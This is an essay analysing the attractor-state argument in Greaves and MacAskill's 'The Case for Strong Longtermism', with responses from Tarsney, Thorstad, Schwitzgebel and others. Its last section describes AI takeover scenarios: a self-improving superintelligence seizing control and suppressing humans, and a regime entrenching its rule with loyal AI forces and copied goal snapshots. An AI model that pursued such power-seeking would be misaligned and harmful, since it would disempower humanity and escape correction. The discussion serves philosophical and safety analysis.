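# Attractor states in Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism"

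## What the paper claims and what its argument needs

Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about our present actions is how they affect the far future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a paper that exists in three versions. Much of their case depends on the idea of an attractor state, a condition that we can expect to last extremely long once the world enters it. Their two main examples are human extinction and rule by a superintelligent AI. They use this idea to answer the obvious worry that the effects of anything we do now will fade long before the far future.

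Greaves and MacAskill did this work at the Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers, economists and psychologists at the University of Oxford studied how to do the most good. The institute opened in 2018, with Greaves as founding director, and closed at the end of July 2025. The first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* came out in the institute's working paper series in September 2019. A much revised version followed on 14 June 2021 under the same title. The third version is a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access volume that Oxford University Press published in September 2025.

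A reader who compared the two versions pointed out in an online post, *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, that the 2021 revision changed much more than the wording. Greaves and MacAskill redefined their main thesis and added replies to two objections. One is cluelessness, the worry that we have no adequate basis for judging whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. The other is fanaticism, the worry that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit should not outweigh a large and certain good. They also renamed the attractor state a "persistent state". In 2019 they had discussed faster technological progress, climate change and world government at some length, but in 2021 they concentrated on extinction and superintelligent AI.

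### Two theses

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish the question of which options are better (the axiological question) from the question of what we ought to do (the deontic one). For both, they judge an option by the information available when someone has to choose, not by how things turn out. The usual way to do this is to calculate expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a 10% chance of saving 50 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 5 lives, even if it saves nobody.

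The axiological thesis of 2021 has two clauses. In the most important decision situations that people face today:

1. every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future;
2. every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future begins at some distant cut-off, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest 100 years from the decision. "Near-best" means proportionally close to the maximum available benefit. They measure benefits against a baseline in which the money or time goes to waste.

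The first clause could be true without the second. This could happen if one charity were the best for both periods but did most of its good within the decade. The thesis is comparative, so neither clause implies that near-future benefits are small in absolute terms.

The thesis is also narrower than it may sound. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to a society's choice of how to spend money with no restriction on the cause, an individual donor's version of the same choice, and the choice of a career. In 2019 they made the stronger claim that in a "wide class" of decisions the best option lies within a fairly small set of options whose long-run effects are best, so that short-run effects do little more than break ties. The newer thesis is easier to defend, but it seems slightly circular, because part of their reason for calling these decisions the most important is that so much of the far future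 depends on them. I don't think the circularity is vicious, since the argument has to establish those large far-future benefits anyway, but it does mean that the thesis doesn't cover most everyday decisions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney discuss the gap between the minimal view that the standard arguments support and a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

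The deontic thesis is that, in the same decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and that does much more good there than in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill argue for it from the premise that, when the stakes are very high, one ought to choose an option that is near-best overall, provided that doing so violates no serious moral constraint and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They argue that today's most important decisions meet these conditions. The deontic thesis then follows, because according to the axiological thesis the near-best options in those decisions have both of the features it requires. People who reject consequentialism (the view that only outcomes determine what is right) can accept the argument, because it leaves room for absolute prohibitions, for instance on torture.

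### The benchmark and the proof

To compare the two periods, Greaves and MacAskill first estimate how much near-future good a given amount of money can do. They use the distribution of insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions as their benchmark. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper limit and admit that they cannot show it is the true one. Some more speculative near-term project might exceed it, as might campaigns on behalf of factory-farmed animals, which they set aside to avoid comparing welfare across species. They also leave out any effects the nets have on the far future. They allow that distributing nets might also be the best way to improve the far future, but they think this unlikely.

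The argument next needs at least one option whose far-future benefit is many times the benchmark. Greaves and MacAskill call the relevant condition the benefit ratio. It holds when the best far-future benefit attainable without net harm in the near future is many times the best attainable near-future benefit. In an appendix they prove that both clauses of the axiological thesis follow from this condition, with one restriction on the first.

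A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the best available near-future benefit is 1 unit, and some option yields 10 units in the far future without doing near-term harm. The best option overall must be worth at least 10, so any option with at least 90% of that value is worth at least 9. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 8 must come from the far future, which is at least eight times the good the option does in the near future.

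In general, if the ratio is n and we count as near-best anything within a fraction ε of the best overall value, every near-best option does at least

(1 − ε)n − 1

times as much good in the far future as in the near future. With n = 100 and the same 90% standard, the multiple is 89. With n = 2 it is 0.8, and the result is no longer of any use to a longtermist.

For the first clause, the same reasoning shows that a near-best option secures at least a fraction 1 − ε − 1/n of the best far-future benefit, or 80% in the example. Here Greaves and MacAskill have to exclude options that do net harm in the near future. Otherwise the options might include one that produces 100 units of far-future benefit and 95 units of near-future harm. That option would be worth only 5 units overall, but it would raise the maximum far-future benefit so high that no sensible option came near it.

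The proof also adds near-future and far-future value to get overall value. This is legitimate if value is total welfare, as Greaves and MacAskill assume for their calculations, and on that assumption I see nothing to dispute in the proof. The only difficulty is showing that n is large in the real world.

### How many future lives

The first reason to expect a large n is the number of people who may come after us. Greaves and MacAskill count all descendants of comparable moral status, including digital beings (conscious minds that run on computers). They take their scenarios from *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), where Newberry calculates each total by multiplying a civilisation's duration by the number of lives it could support per century. The figures are loosely rounded to powers of ten.

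| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The first row is based on humanity lasting about a million years, with a steady population of about 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100. A million years is reasonable given how long other mammal species last and how often natural catastrophes occur. For the Solar System, Newberry multiplies the population by about two billion, the ratio of the Sun's power output to the power that sustains all life on Earth.

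The expected number of future lives is the sum of each scenario's total multiplied by its probability. Because the totals differ by many powers of ten, the largest scenario with any real probability tends to dominate the sum. A 0.01% credence in the Milky Way scenario without digital life contributes 10^32 lives by itself. Pessimistic scenarios have far less effect, since a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

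Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, and they use that as their main figure. In 2019 they used 10^15, which they called conservative, and Newberry's overall estimate is about 10^30. Giving the plain Solar System scenario a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to reach 10^24.

Still, Newberry concedes that the evidence is weaker for larger scenarios, and the largest ones determine the average. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this concern, so they also run the argument on two fallback figures. Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in the plain Solar System scenario and zero credence in digital minds or settlement beyond the Solar System. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, is the figure in the Earth-only row, with zero credence in anything larger.

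Even the restricted figure does not depend on humanity being likely to survive for long. In the institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thornley derives it from a 0.1% chance that people survive until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives per century.

Suppose that extinction would forfeit all the expected lives, and that a society spends $1 billion on preventing it. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, the spending matches bednets if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 400 million. On the main estimate of 10^24, a reduction of one in 4 quintillion (4 × 10^18) is enough. The choice among the three figures therefore matters a good deal. With 10^24 lives at stake, an error of a factor of a thousand in the benchmark would hardly affect the comparison, while with 10^14 a modest error could change the verdict on some projects.

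### Why later lives must count in full

These totals give a life a million years from now the same weight as a life today. Many economists would not. They apply a positive rate of pure time preference, which means giving well-being less weight simply because it comes later. (Allowing for the chance that a future benefit never arrives is a separate matter, and expected value already takes care of it.)

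Greaves and MacAskill assume a discount rate of zero and call this nearly essential to their argument. The 2019 version shows why, using a rate of 1% a year and a population whose size and average well-being stay constant forever. Everything after the first century then makes up only about 37% of the discounted total. Greaves and MacAskill put this later portion at about a third of the first century's amount. The correct figure is nearer three-fifths, but their point still holds. At that rate, a life a thousand years from now counts for roughly one twenty-thousandth of a life today, so the very large numbers in the table would do little to support the argument.

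Nearly all moral philosophers accept a zero rate. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that some disagree, thinking we may care more about our contemporaries than about distant strangers, but they doubt that such partiality could justify a discount steep enough to defeat the argument.

Economists are harder to persuade of a zero rate. In a survey of experts on discounting that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% favoured a rate at or very near zero. The median among the others was 1%, the same rate as in the paper's example. So someone who shares the typical dissenting economist's view can reject the argument at this point, however large the future may be. I find the case for zero persuasive, since it is hard to see why a person's pain should matter less because of the date, but a zero rate is a moral premise that estimates of future population can't establish.

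### The missing step

Suppose we grant the vast future and the zero rate. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill wrote the difference in expected value between two actions as

t · ΔS + (T − t) · ΔL

where t is the length of the near future, T is the length of the whole future, and ΔS and ΔL are the average differences that the choice makes per unit of time in the near and the far future. A 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years gives an expected T of 10 million years. If the near future is one century, the far future is then about 100,000 times as long, and ΔL can be 100,000 times smaller than ΔS and still carry equal weight.

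Greaves and MacAskill rightly call this a plausibility argument, because nothing in it shows that ΔL reaches even that level. ΔL is an average over the entire far future, so if an action's expected effects wash out within a few centuries, a longer future (a larger T) lowers ΔL in proportion and leaves the product of the two unchanged.

Another reason for Greaves and MacAskill's optimism is that most governments, firms and donors favour quick results, and so have probably left the best long-run projects unfunded. But they note that this helps only if such projects existed in the first place. In 2019 they regarded the possibility that there are none as the most serious objection to their view. The size of the future matters to a decision today only if something we can do now predictably changes how that future goes.

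## How an attractor state makes an effect last, and whether extinction and survival qualify

The washing-out hypothesis is Greaves and MacAskill's name for the worry that expected effects fade too quickly. If it were true of every option we have, strong longtermism would be false.

The hypothesis is about expected effects, not actual ones. Crossing the road a minute later can change who meets whom, and therefore who is born, and these effects may never end. But nobody can foresee them, so they give no reason to prefer crossing at one time over the other. Greaves and MacAskill accept that expected effects wash out in trivial decisions, such as whether to click one's fingers. Their argument requires only that someone with money to spend has at least one option whose expected effects last.

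### The definition

Their recipe for finding such an option has five steps:

1. Take the set of all states the world could be in at a single moment, specified in full detail. The history of the universe is a path through this set.
2. An attractor state is a subset A of these momentary states. If the world is in A, then, given how the universe works, the expected time it stays in A is extremely long.
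3. At least two such subsets exist, and they differ significantly in value.
4. The world is not yet in any of them, but might settle into one in the foreseeable future.
5. Something we can do now changes the probability that the world ends up in a better one.

If all this holds, the effect of acting cannot fade quickly, because the definition requires long duration. Whether anything in the real world fits that definition is an empirical question. An attractor state need not be static. For example, "humanity is extinct" covers countless arrangements of matter, and the world can move among them forever without leaving the subset.

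The second step uses the 2021 wording. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill wrote instead that a world which enters A "tends to remain" there for an extremely long time. A state can meet the 2021 condition without meeting the 2019 one. Suppose a civilisation has a 99% chance of collapsing within a century and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. Its expected duration is about 10 million years, so it meets the 2021 condition, although it would be odd to say that it tends to last. The later definition therefore includes states that will probably be brief, provided they have a small chance of lasting an extremely long time. Greaves and MacAskill also relaxed the fourth step, changing "fairly likely" to "might" in describing whether the world will settle into one of the states.

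The term "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where an attractor draws in nearby states, as a ball on a slope rolls into the valley below. Greaves and MacAskill require only that the world stays in the subset once it is there, so a condition that the world could reach only by a freak accident would still count if it then lasted long enough.

### Why both states must last

The following example, which is not from the paper, illustrates the role of duration. Suppose the world is always in one of two states, one better than the other. Each century, a world in the better state has probability a of moving to the worse one, and a world in the worse state has probability b of moving to the better one. An action today raises the probability of being in the better state by D.

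After one century the advantage has shrunk to D(1 − a − b). The a appears because the world may have lost the better state, and the b because it might have reached the better state without our help. After n centuries the advantage is

D(1 − a − b)^n

and the sum over all centuries is D/(a + b). This is the expected number of extra centuries in the better state.

Let D be one percentage point. If a and b are both one in 10,000, the action gains 50 centuries. If a stays the same but b rises to 10%, the gain falls to about ten years. The better state is just as durable in both cases, but in the second the world would soon have recovered from the worse state anyway. A reform that lasts for millennia therefore does little for the far future if somebody else would have carried it out a generation later.

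### Extinction and survival

Human extinction fits the definition very well. If humans die out, the chance that they evolve again is tiny, so b is practically zero and the total gain becomes D/a. For a given D, the gain then depends on how long humanity lasts if it avoids extinction now. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill called survival an attractor state only "to a lesser extent". In 2021 they dropped the qualification, arguing that humanity's expected future is vast despite significant risks.

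Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of humanity's future is 10^10 lives per century for 10^4 centuries. On that estimate, reducing the near-term risk of extinction by one in 100 million (10^-8) adds a million lives in expectation. A constant extinction risk of one in 10,000 per century would give the same expected duration, and so the same million lives. If the continuing risk is instead 1% per century, humanity can expect to last only about 100 more centuries, and the same reduction adds about 10,000 expected lives.

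Even after that hundredfold loss, preventing extinction could match bednets. With a continuing 1% risk, $1 billion spent on preventing extinction would have to lower the near-term risk by one in 4 million, instead of one in 400 million, to do as much good as the nets. Whether $1 billion can achieve this depends on the particular projects, not on the definition of an attractor state.

The example also conflicts with the fourth step, because humanity already exists. If its existence is an attractor state, the world is in one now. The arithmetic still holds, since lowering the chance of leaving a good state works just as well as raising the chance of entering it. Alternatively, the example fits the fourth step if the better attractor state is secure survival, with the risk of extinction permanently low. The world is clearly not in that state yet, and whether it ever will be is the main point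 in dispute below.

The third step, that the two states differ in value, also needs an assumption. On the total view, survival is much better than extinction only if future lives are good on average. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill conceded that this part of the case is fairly fragile. Some people doubt that average welfare will be positive, and some give suffering more weight than happiness. Others hold that failing to create happy people is no great loss, in which case extinction is far less bad than one would infer from the number of future lives.

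### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, worked out how durable an effect has to be before it outweighs near-term good. He considers attempts to put the world into some state S when it would otherwise have been outside S, and lists four conditions for success:

- importance: being in S is significantly better, at any given time, than being outside it;
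- tractability: we can significantly raise the probability of S;
- persistence: once in S, the world tends to stay there;
- complement persistence: once outside S, the world tends to stay outside.

The last two correspond to a low a and a low b in the illustration above. Tarsney doesn't claim that every lasting effect depends on an attractor state. If moral progress were a random walk, equally likely to go up or down at each step, one step up today would improve our expected position at every later date without putting the world into any lasting state.

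In Tarsney's example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on making it more likely that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. The public health spending would yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). For the other option, Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for those thousand years, the probability would rise by one percentage point. The philanthropist's share of that effort would raise it by 2 × 10^-14. Tarsney calls this figure almost certainly far too pessimistic, and chooses it because it is unfavourable to longtermism.

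After the thousand years, what he calls exogenous nullifying events can cancel the effect. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out instead, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or aliens might have arrived, so a civilisation would have existed anyway. If such events have a combined rate of r per year, the chance that the effect lasts t years is e^(−rt), which falls in the same way as the advantage in the two-state example.

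Tarsney combines this decay with two pictures of the future. In the steady-state version humanity stays on Earth for up to 500 million years and produces the same value each year as today. The expected value of the grant is then

p · v · ∫ e^(−rt) dt

where p is the change in probability, v is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, and the integral runs over those 500 million years. In the settlement version, humanity spreads outwards in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of settled stars, and with it the value at stake, grows roughly with the cube of time. Cubic growth can outpace the decay for a long while, though the decay always wins in the end.

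The table gives the value of the $1 million grant as a multiple of the value of the health spending.

| Cancelling events per year | With space settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, the longtermist grant does better if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or roughly 1.3% a century. Tarsney finds this plausible but not obvious. Without settlement, r must be below about 0.000000012 a year, or one in 800,000 a century. This is extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed it on its own. But the threshold is so low largely because p is tiny. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, and civilisation in the Solar System becomes 100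 times as valuable as today, the threshold without settlement rises to 0.006 a year, which Tarsney considers entirely realistic.

He then argues that choosing a single best guess for r is a mistake, because we are uncertain about both r and which picture is right. Suppose we give settlement only a one in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, a one in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. The grant is then worth at least 47 times the health spending. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports vast numbers of digital minds raises the multiple to more than 150 billion.

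Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views it holds only because of minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs (the problem of fanaticism). He also suspects that we should be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years, not billions. If r is one in 100,000, for instance, nearly all the expected value arrives within the first million years or so. He thinks preventing extinction probably has more lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail.

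### If the risk never falls

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the Global Priorities Institute, presses the point about continuing danger in *High risk, low reward*. His target is a common pair of beliefs: that the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) is high, and that reducing it therefore has astronomical value. In his simplest model every century has the same value v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

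v(1 − r)/r

which at a risk of 20% is only four centuries' worth.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The gain is fv, whatever the level of risk. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century of human life, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, a given cut is worth less the higher the risk in later centuries, so expecting that risk to stay high weakens the case for reducing risk now.

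Assuming that later centuries are more valuable helps less than one might expect. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth only about 4.5 times the present century. The astronomical figures could still hold under the "time of perils" hypothesis that today's danger is temporary and that humanity will be almost safe if it survives the next few centuries. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.1% a century, the same 10% cut is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably not reach safety.

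Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so soon or so far. He argues that the hope of growing wisdom is vague, and that settling nearby planets would protect us from asteroids but do little against engineered diseases or a hostile superintelligence. He considers an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who fear extinction blame new technology. He leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the perils, which he says raises too many questions for one paper. That is a large omission here, because one of the main reasons people give for expecting lasting safety is that a superintelligence could control every other danger.

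In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also warns against confusing the risk in one century with the total risk over a long future. Humanity must keep its average risk below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this confusion because they multiply a reduction in near-term risk by the expected number of later lives. But that expected number must account for later risks, and a constant risk of 20% per century would reduce it to tens of billions.

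The usual reply is that a constant rate is the wrong model. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes dangers that recur for as long as we are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers of transition, which we may face only once. If superintelligent AI turns out to be impossible, or if we survive its arrival, that risk may not return. A benevolent superintelligence or the settlement of space might also suppress the remaining risks permanently. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5 or 10%, a figure he told a reader was his subjective judgement.

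Even so, a small probability of safety makes a large difference. In the Earth-only case, suppose we are 95% confident that the risk will stay at 1% a century and think there is a 5% chance that it will be one in 10,000. Humanity's expected future is then about 600 centuries instead of 100, and a 10^-8 reduction in near-term risk is worth about 60,000 lives instead of 10,000. The safer possibility accounts for most of the total. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies more generally that Thorstad's result requires us to be almost certain that risk will never fall to nearly nothing.

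This reply seems correct but incomplete. Thorstad has shown that the largest estimates depend on a future fall in risk, and he has given good reasons to doubt that one is likely. He hasn't shown that the probability of such a fall is negligible, which he would need to do to remove it from an expected value calculation. But nobody has good evidence that the probability is 5% rather than a thousandth of that.

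### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends the more sweeping conclusion that we cannot be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. One of his three arguments starts from the possibility that the universe lasts forever and every action has infinitely many good and bad effects. Expected values are then undefined, and any finite benefit makes no difference to the comparison.

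Schwitzgebel's second argument is about cluelessness. If humanity is almost bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years and badly damage the planet in the process, dying out peacefully now might be better over a billion years, because dolphins and other animals would inherit a healthier Earth. With his made-up numbers, it is about twice as good. He isn't recommending extinction, but he thinks this story is about as credible as the longtermist one and that we have no good way to choose between them.

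According to the remaining argument, preventing extinction is good for the distant future, but the expected benefit is negligible. A donation today can make a difference in a billion years only if an unbroken chain of events connects the two. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, the chance that it lasts that long is below one in 10^1,000,000. Even if humanity becomes nearly safe, with a 1% chance of failure per million years, only about 0.004% of the original effect remains after a billion years.

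Uncertainty about the failure rate weakens this argument too, because most of the expected value comes from the possibility that the chain is far more durable. The argument also depends on the choice of a billion years. At a failure rate of 1% per million years, 99% of the effect remains after the first million, and the Earth-only estimate of 10^14 lives covers no more time than that. Schwitzgebel supports planning for the next several centuries and approves of much of what longtermists recommend in practice. His objection most weakens the estimates that assume billions of years of settlement across the Solar System or the galaxy, including the 10^24 lives that Greaves and MacAskill use as their main figure.

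### Who might replace us

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill revised the case for extinction as an attractor state. Humans would almost certainly not evolve again, but he now stresses that another civilisation might replace us. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

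Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and only secondarily whether anyone does. MacAskill suggests that if we expect the replacements to be as good as our own descendants, preventing extinction might be worth, for example, 75% less than the usual calculation implies. This figure fits his probabilities, because two successive 50% chances of replacement leave a 25% chance that no one replaces us.

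A factor of four is small beside the uncertainties in Tarsney's model, and it hardly applies to the Earth-only estimate, which covers only one million years, when a replacement species would need 100 million years to evolve. Over the much longer futures behind the larger estimates, though, the revision means that a longtermist has to believe more than that a future with civilisation is better than an empty one. MacAskill points out that we must also judge that the civilisations that might replace ours would not be much better than it. That requires predicting the quality of a distant civilisation, which the focus on extinction seemed to make unnecessary.

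## Advanced AI as an attractor state: takeover and entrenched rule

Greaves and MacAskill's other main example concerns who controls the future rather than whether anyone survives. If a superintelligent AI came to rule civilisation, its goals could affect everyone who lived afterwards, for better or worse.

### From climate change to superintelligence

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill gave three examples of attractor states other than extinction and survival. Climate change could slow economic growth indefinitely, reduce the population that the planet can support, or destroy ecosystems that never recover. A world government might grow out of the United Nations, follow a third world war, or form when one country dominates the rest. Its constitution might then constrain people indefinitely. The third example was artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI more intelligent than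 humans. The code that determines an AI's goals can last forever, because it can be moved to new machines as old ones wear out.

Climate change is the weakest of these examples. A hotter world would be an attractor state only if it were permanently worse to live in. Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that this is unclear, since warming might mainly force people through a difficult period of adaptation.

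Greaves and MacAskill give an illustrative calculation for world government. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one forms within a century, and that $1 billion in grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better. Suppose also that this improvement has a 0.1% chance of lasting until civilisation ends. If there are 10^15 future lives, a $10,000 donation then does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with about three if it is spent on bednets at their 2019 price. The assumption about persistence is modest, but the other figures are guesses, and if any one of them were a hundred times smaller, bednets would do more good.

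The 2021 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" dropped climate change and reduced totalitarian world government to a footnote. It kept the reasons for thinking that such a government would last (constant surveillance, AI police, and an army that cannot stage a coup) as part of the new entrenchment scenario.

### How an AI might come to rule

In the takeover scenario, people build an AI of roughly human ability that can design better versions of itself, and it quickly becomes superintelligent. Whatever its aims, it can achieve them better if it has more resources and nobody can stop it, so it has a reason to seize control and eliminate or permanently suppress humans. Greaves and MacAskill think it would probably succeed, because its abilities would far exceed ours. They give this argument in one paragraph and rely on books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell for the details.

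In the entrenched-rule scenario, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence first, with a large enough lead to dominate the world, and its leader suppresses competing ideologies. AI police prevent rebellions, and an AI army removes the danger of a coup. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Programmers might write those goals in directly, the AI might learn them from the leader's speech and behaviour, or the successor might be a digital emulation of the leader's brain.

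The AI police and army matter because a dictator today depends on people who may change sides. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Part of this apparatus already exists. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has greatly reduced the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. But a ruler with AI surveillance still needs human supporters if people have to act on what it finds.

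Both scenarios end with a superintelligence that never ages, can monitor all of society, and can copy itself as easily as we copy software. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that its rule could last as long as civilisation does. The example fits the definition of an attractor state more neatly than extinction does, because it compares futures under AI rulers with different goals, and the world is clearly not in any of these states yet. But preventing a takeover this decade does little for the far future if another AI takes over 20 years later.

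### Why the argument wants this case

On person-affecting views in population ethics, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that, on such views, premature extinction is at worst neutral in itself, because people who are never born are not worse off.

The AI scenarios largely avoid this problem, because they expect a large population whoever is in charge. An AI that wanted to build temples, do research or make paperclips would benefit from settling space and having a huge workforce. Most of the workers might be AIs, but their lives would matter morally if they were conscious. A human dictator might also want many human followers. Our influence would then be on how well these lives go. The same reasoning works for someone who expects the future to be bad overall, who would have no reason to prevent extinction but would still want to make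 the future less bad.

The argument still fails on a few views. Suppose one AI ruler would give a trillion people lives at welfare level 8, and another would give a trillion different people lives at level 3. On "narrow" person-affecting views, these futures are incomparable because nobody exists in both. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views because of this implication. "Wide" views pair each person in one future with someone in the other, so they rank the first future higher. If one population is larger, they typically pair the smaller one with part of it. The argument also fails on theories that make populations of different sizes always incomparable, which Greaves and MacAskill find implausible too.

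If an AI takeover left no humans and the AI workers had no conscious experiences, there would be nobody whose life could go well or badly. In terms of welfare, this would be the same as extinction, so the person-affecting objection would again apply in full. Entrenched rule over a large human population doesn't have this weakness.

### Would an AI-run civilisation be worse?

The takeover example also depends on the premise that a civilisation built by AI would be worse than one under human control. The premise is needed because an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, so the point about replacement civilisations in MacAskill's 2025 essay applies here too. The deaths of people alive at the time would be a terrible harm, but mostly a near-future one, so they can't support a claim about the far future.

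We have reasons to expect an AI civilisation to be worse than a human-run one. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with welfare would make its workers happy only if that made them more useful, whereas people in charge of their own future care at least about themselves. But conscious AIs might have good lives anyway, and humans might treat their digital workers no better.

MacAskill thinks most readers will judge the AI civilisation to be worse, but his point is mainly about consistency. Some longtermists say we can predictably improve the far future only by ensuring it contains a civilisation, because the quality of distant civilisations is too hard to predict. They can't also treat preventing AI takeover as an obvious priority. Someone willing to judge AI rule worse, meanwhile, has no strong reason to refuse to compare, for example, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated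 by China. One possible reply is that human-directed futures resemble each other much more than they resemble AI-directed ones. MacAskill answers that human-directed futures probably still differ dramatically in value.

### How goals could be made to last

Greaves and MacAskill spend only a few sentences on why AI rule would endure. The fullest argument is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), where Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman claim that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't assume superintelligence, only AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

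Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world is locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This is broader than an attractor state. If a country's victory in a war made some distant outcomes much more likely, that could count as lock-in even if its government kept changing. The definition also doesn't require change to be impossible, so a ruler who could give up power but almost certainly never will has still locked something in. One drawback, they admit, is that the definition treats a rash decision to freeze one's values the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument.

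Their first mechanism is storage. We can't tell what the Bible's writers would say about modern dilemmas, because writing preserved too little of what they thought. An institution with AGI could preserve a whole mind, either an emulated human or an AI that had studied the founders' wishes in detail, and consult it about new cases.

Copying protects the stored mind against damage. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority version, the chance of error falls to about one in 3,400, and with five copies it falls to about one in 100,000. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread them around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

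The AIs doing the work have to learn, and learning may change their goals even if the original mind is stored perfectly. For important decisions, the institution could therefore restart the original mind and explain the situation to it. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways and see whether they agree. It could regularly return the working AIs to an earlier, tested state, and have AIs with less exposure to new ideas supervise those with more.

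Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then consider why past governments have fallen and how a dominant institution with loyal AGI might avoid falling.

| Past cause of change | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government, or overwhelming military dominance |
| Ageing and death | Communist leaders' successors had different views | Rulers or AI systems that do not age |
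| New technology | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | An unassailable lead, or an end to major inventions |
| Rebellion | Soldiers joined coups or allowed them | AI forces that share the institution's goals |

The importance of ageing is uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

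In 2022, renting enough computing power for one human-level AI observer cost around $10 an hour, or almost $90,000 a year for each person under surveillance. If prices fell sixfold each decade, the slow end of the historical range, the annual cost per person would be about $2,400 after 20 years. A dominant institution might need much less surveillance than this, as long as it could stop others from acquiring dangerous weapons, building up a rival power or escaping into space. The main rival it might be unable to stop is an alien civilisation, which could be just as powerful, but any such meeting is probably billions of years away.

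Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about storage and outside threats as solid, but are less sure that AIs can be given the right goals and made to keep them. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could survive that long by stopping all progress. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last that long. A stagnant regime that ruled the Earth for a million years would govern about the 10^14 lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, far fewer than the 10^24 in their main estimate, which depends on expansion into space.

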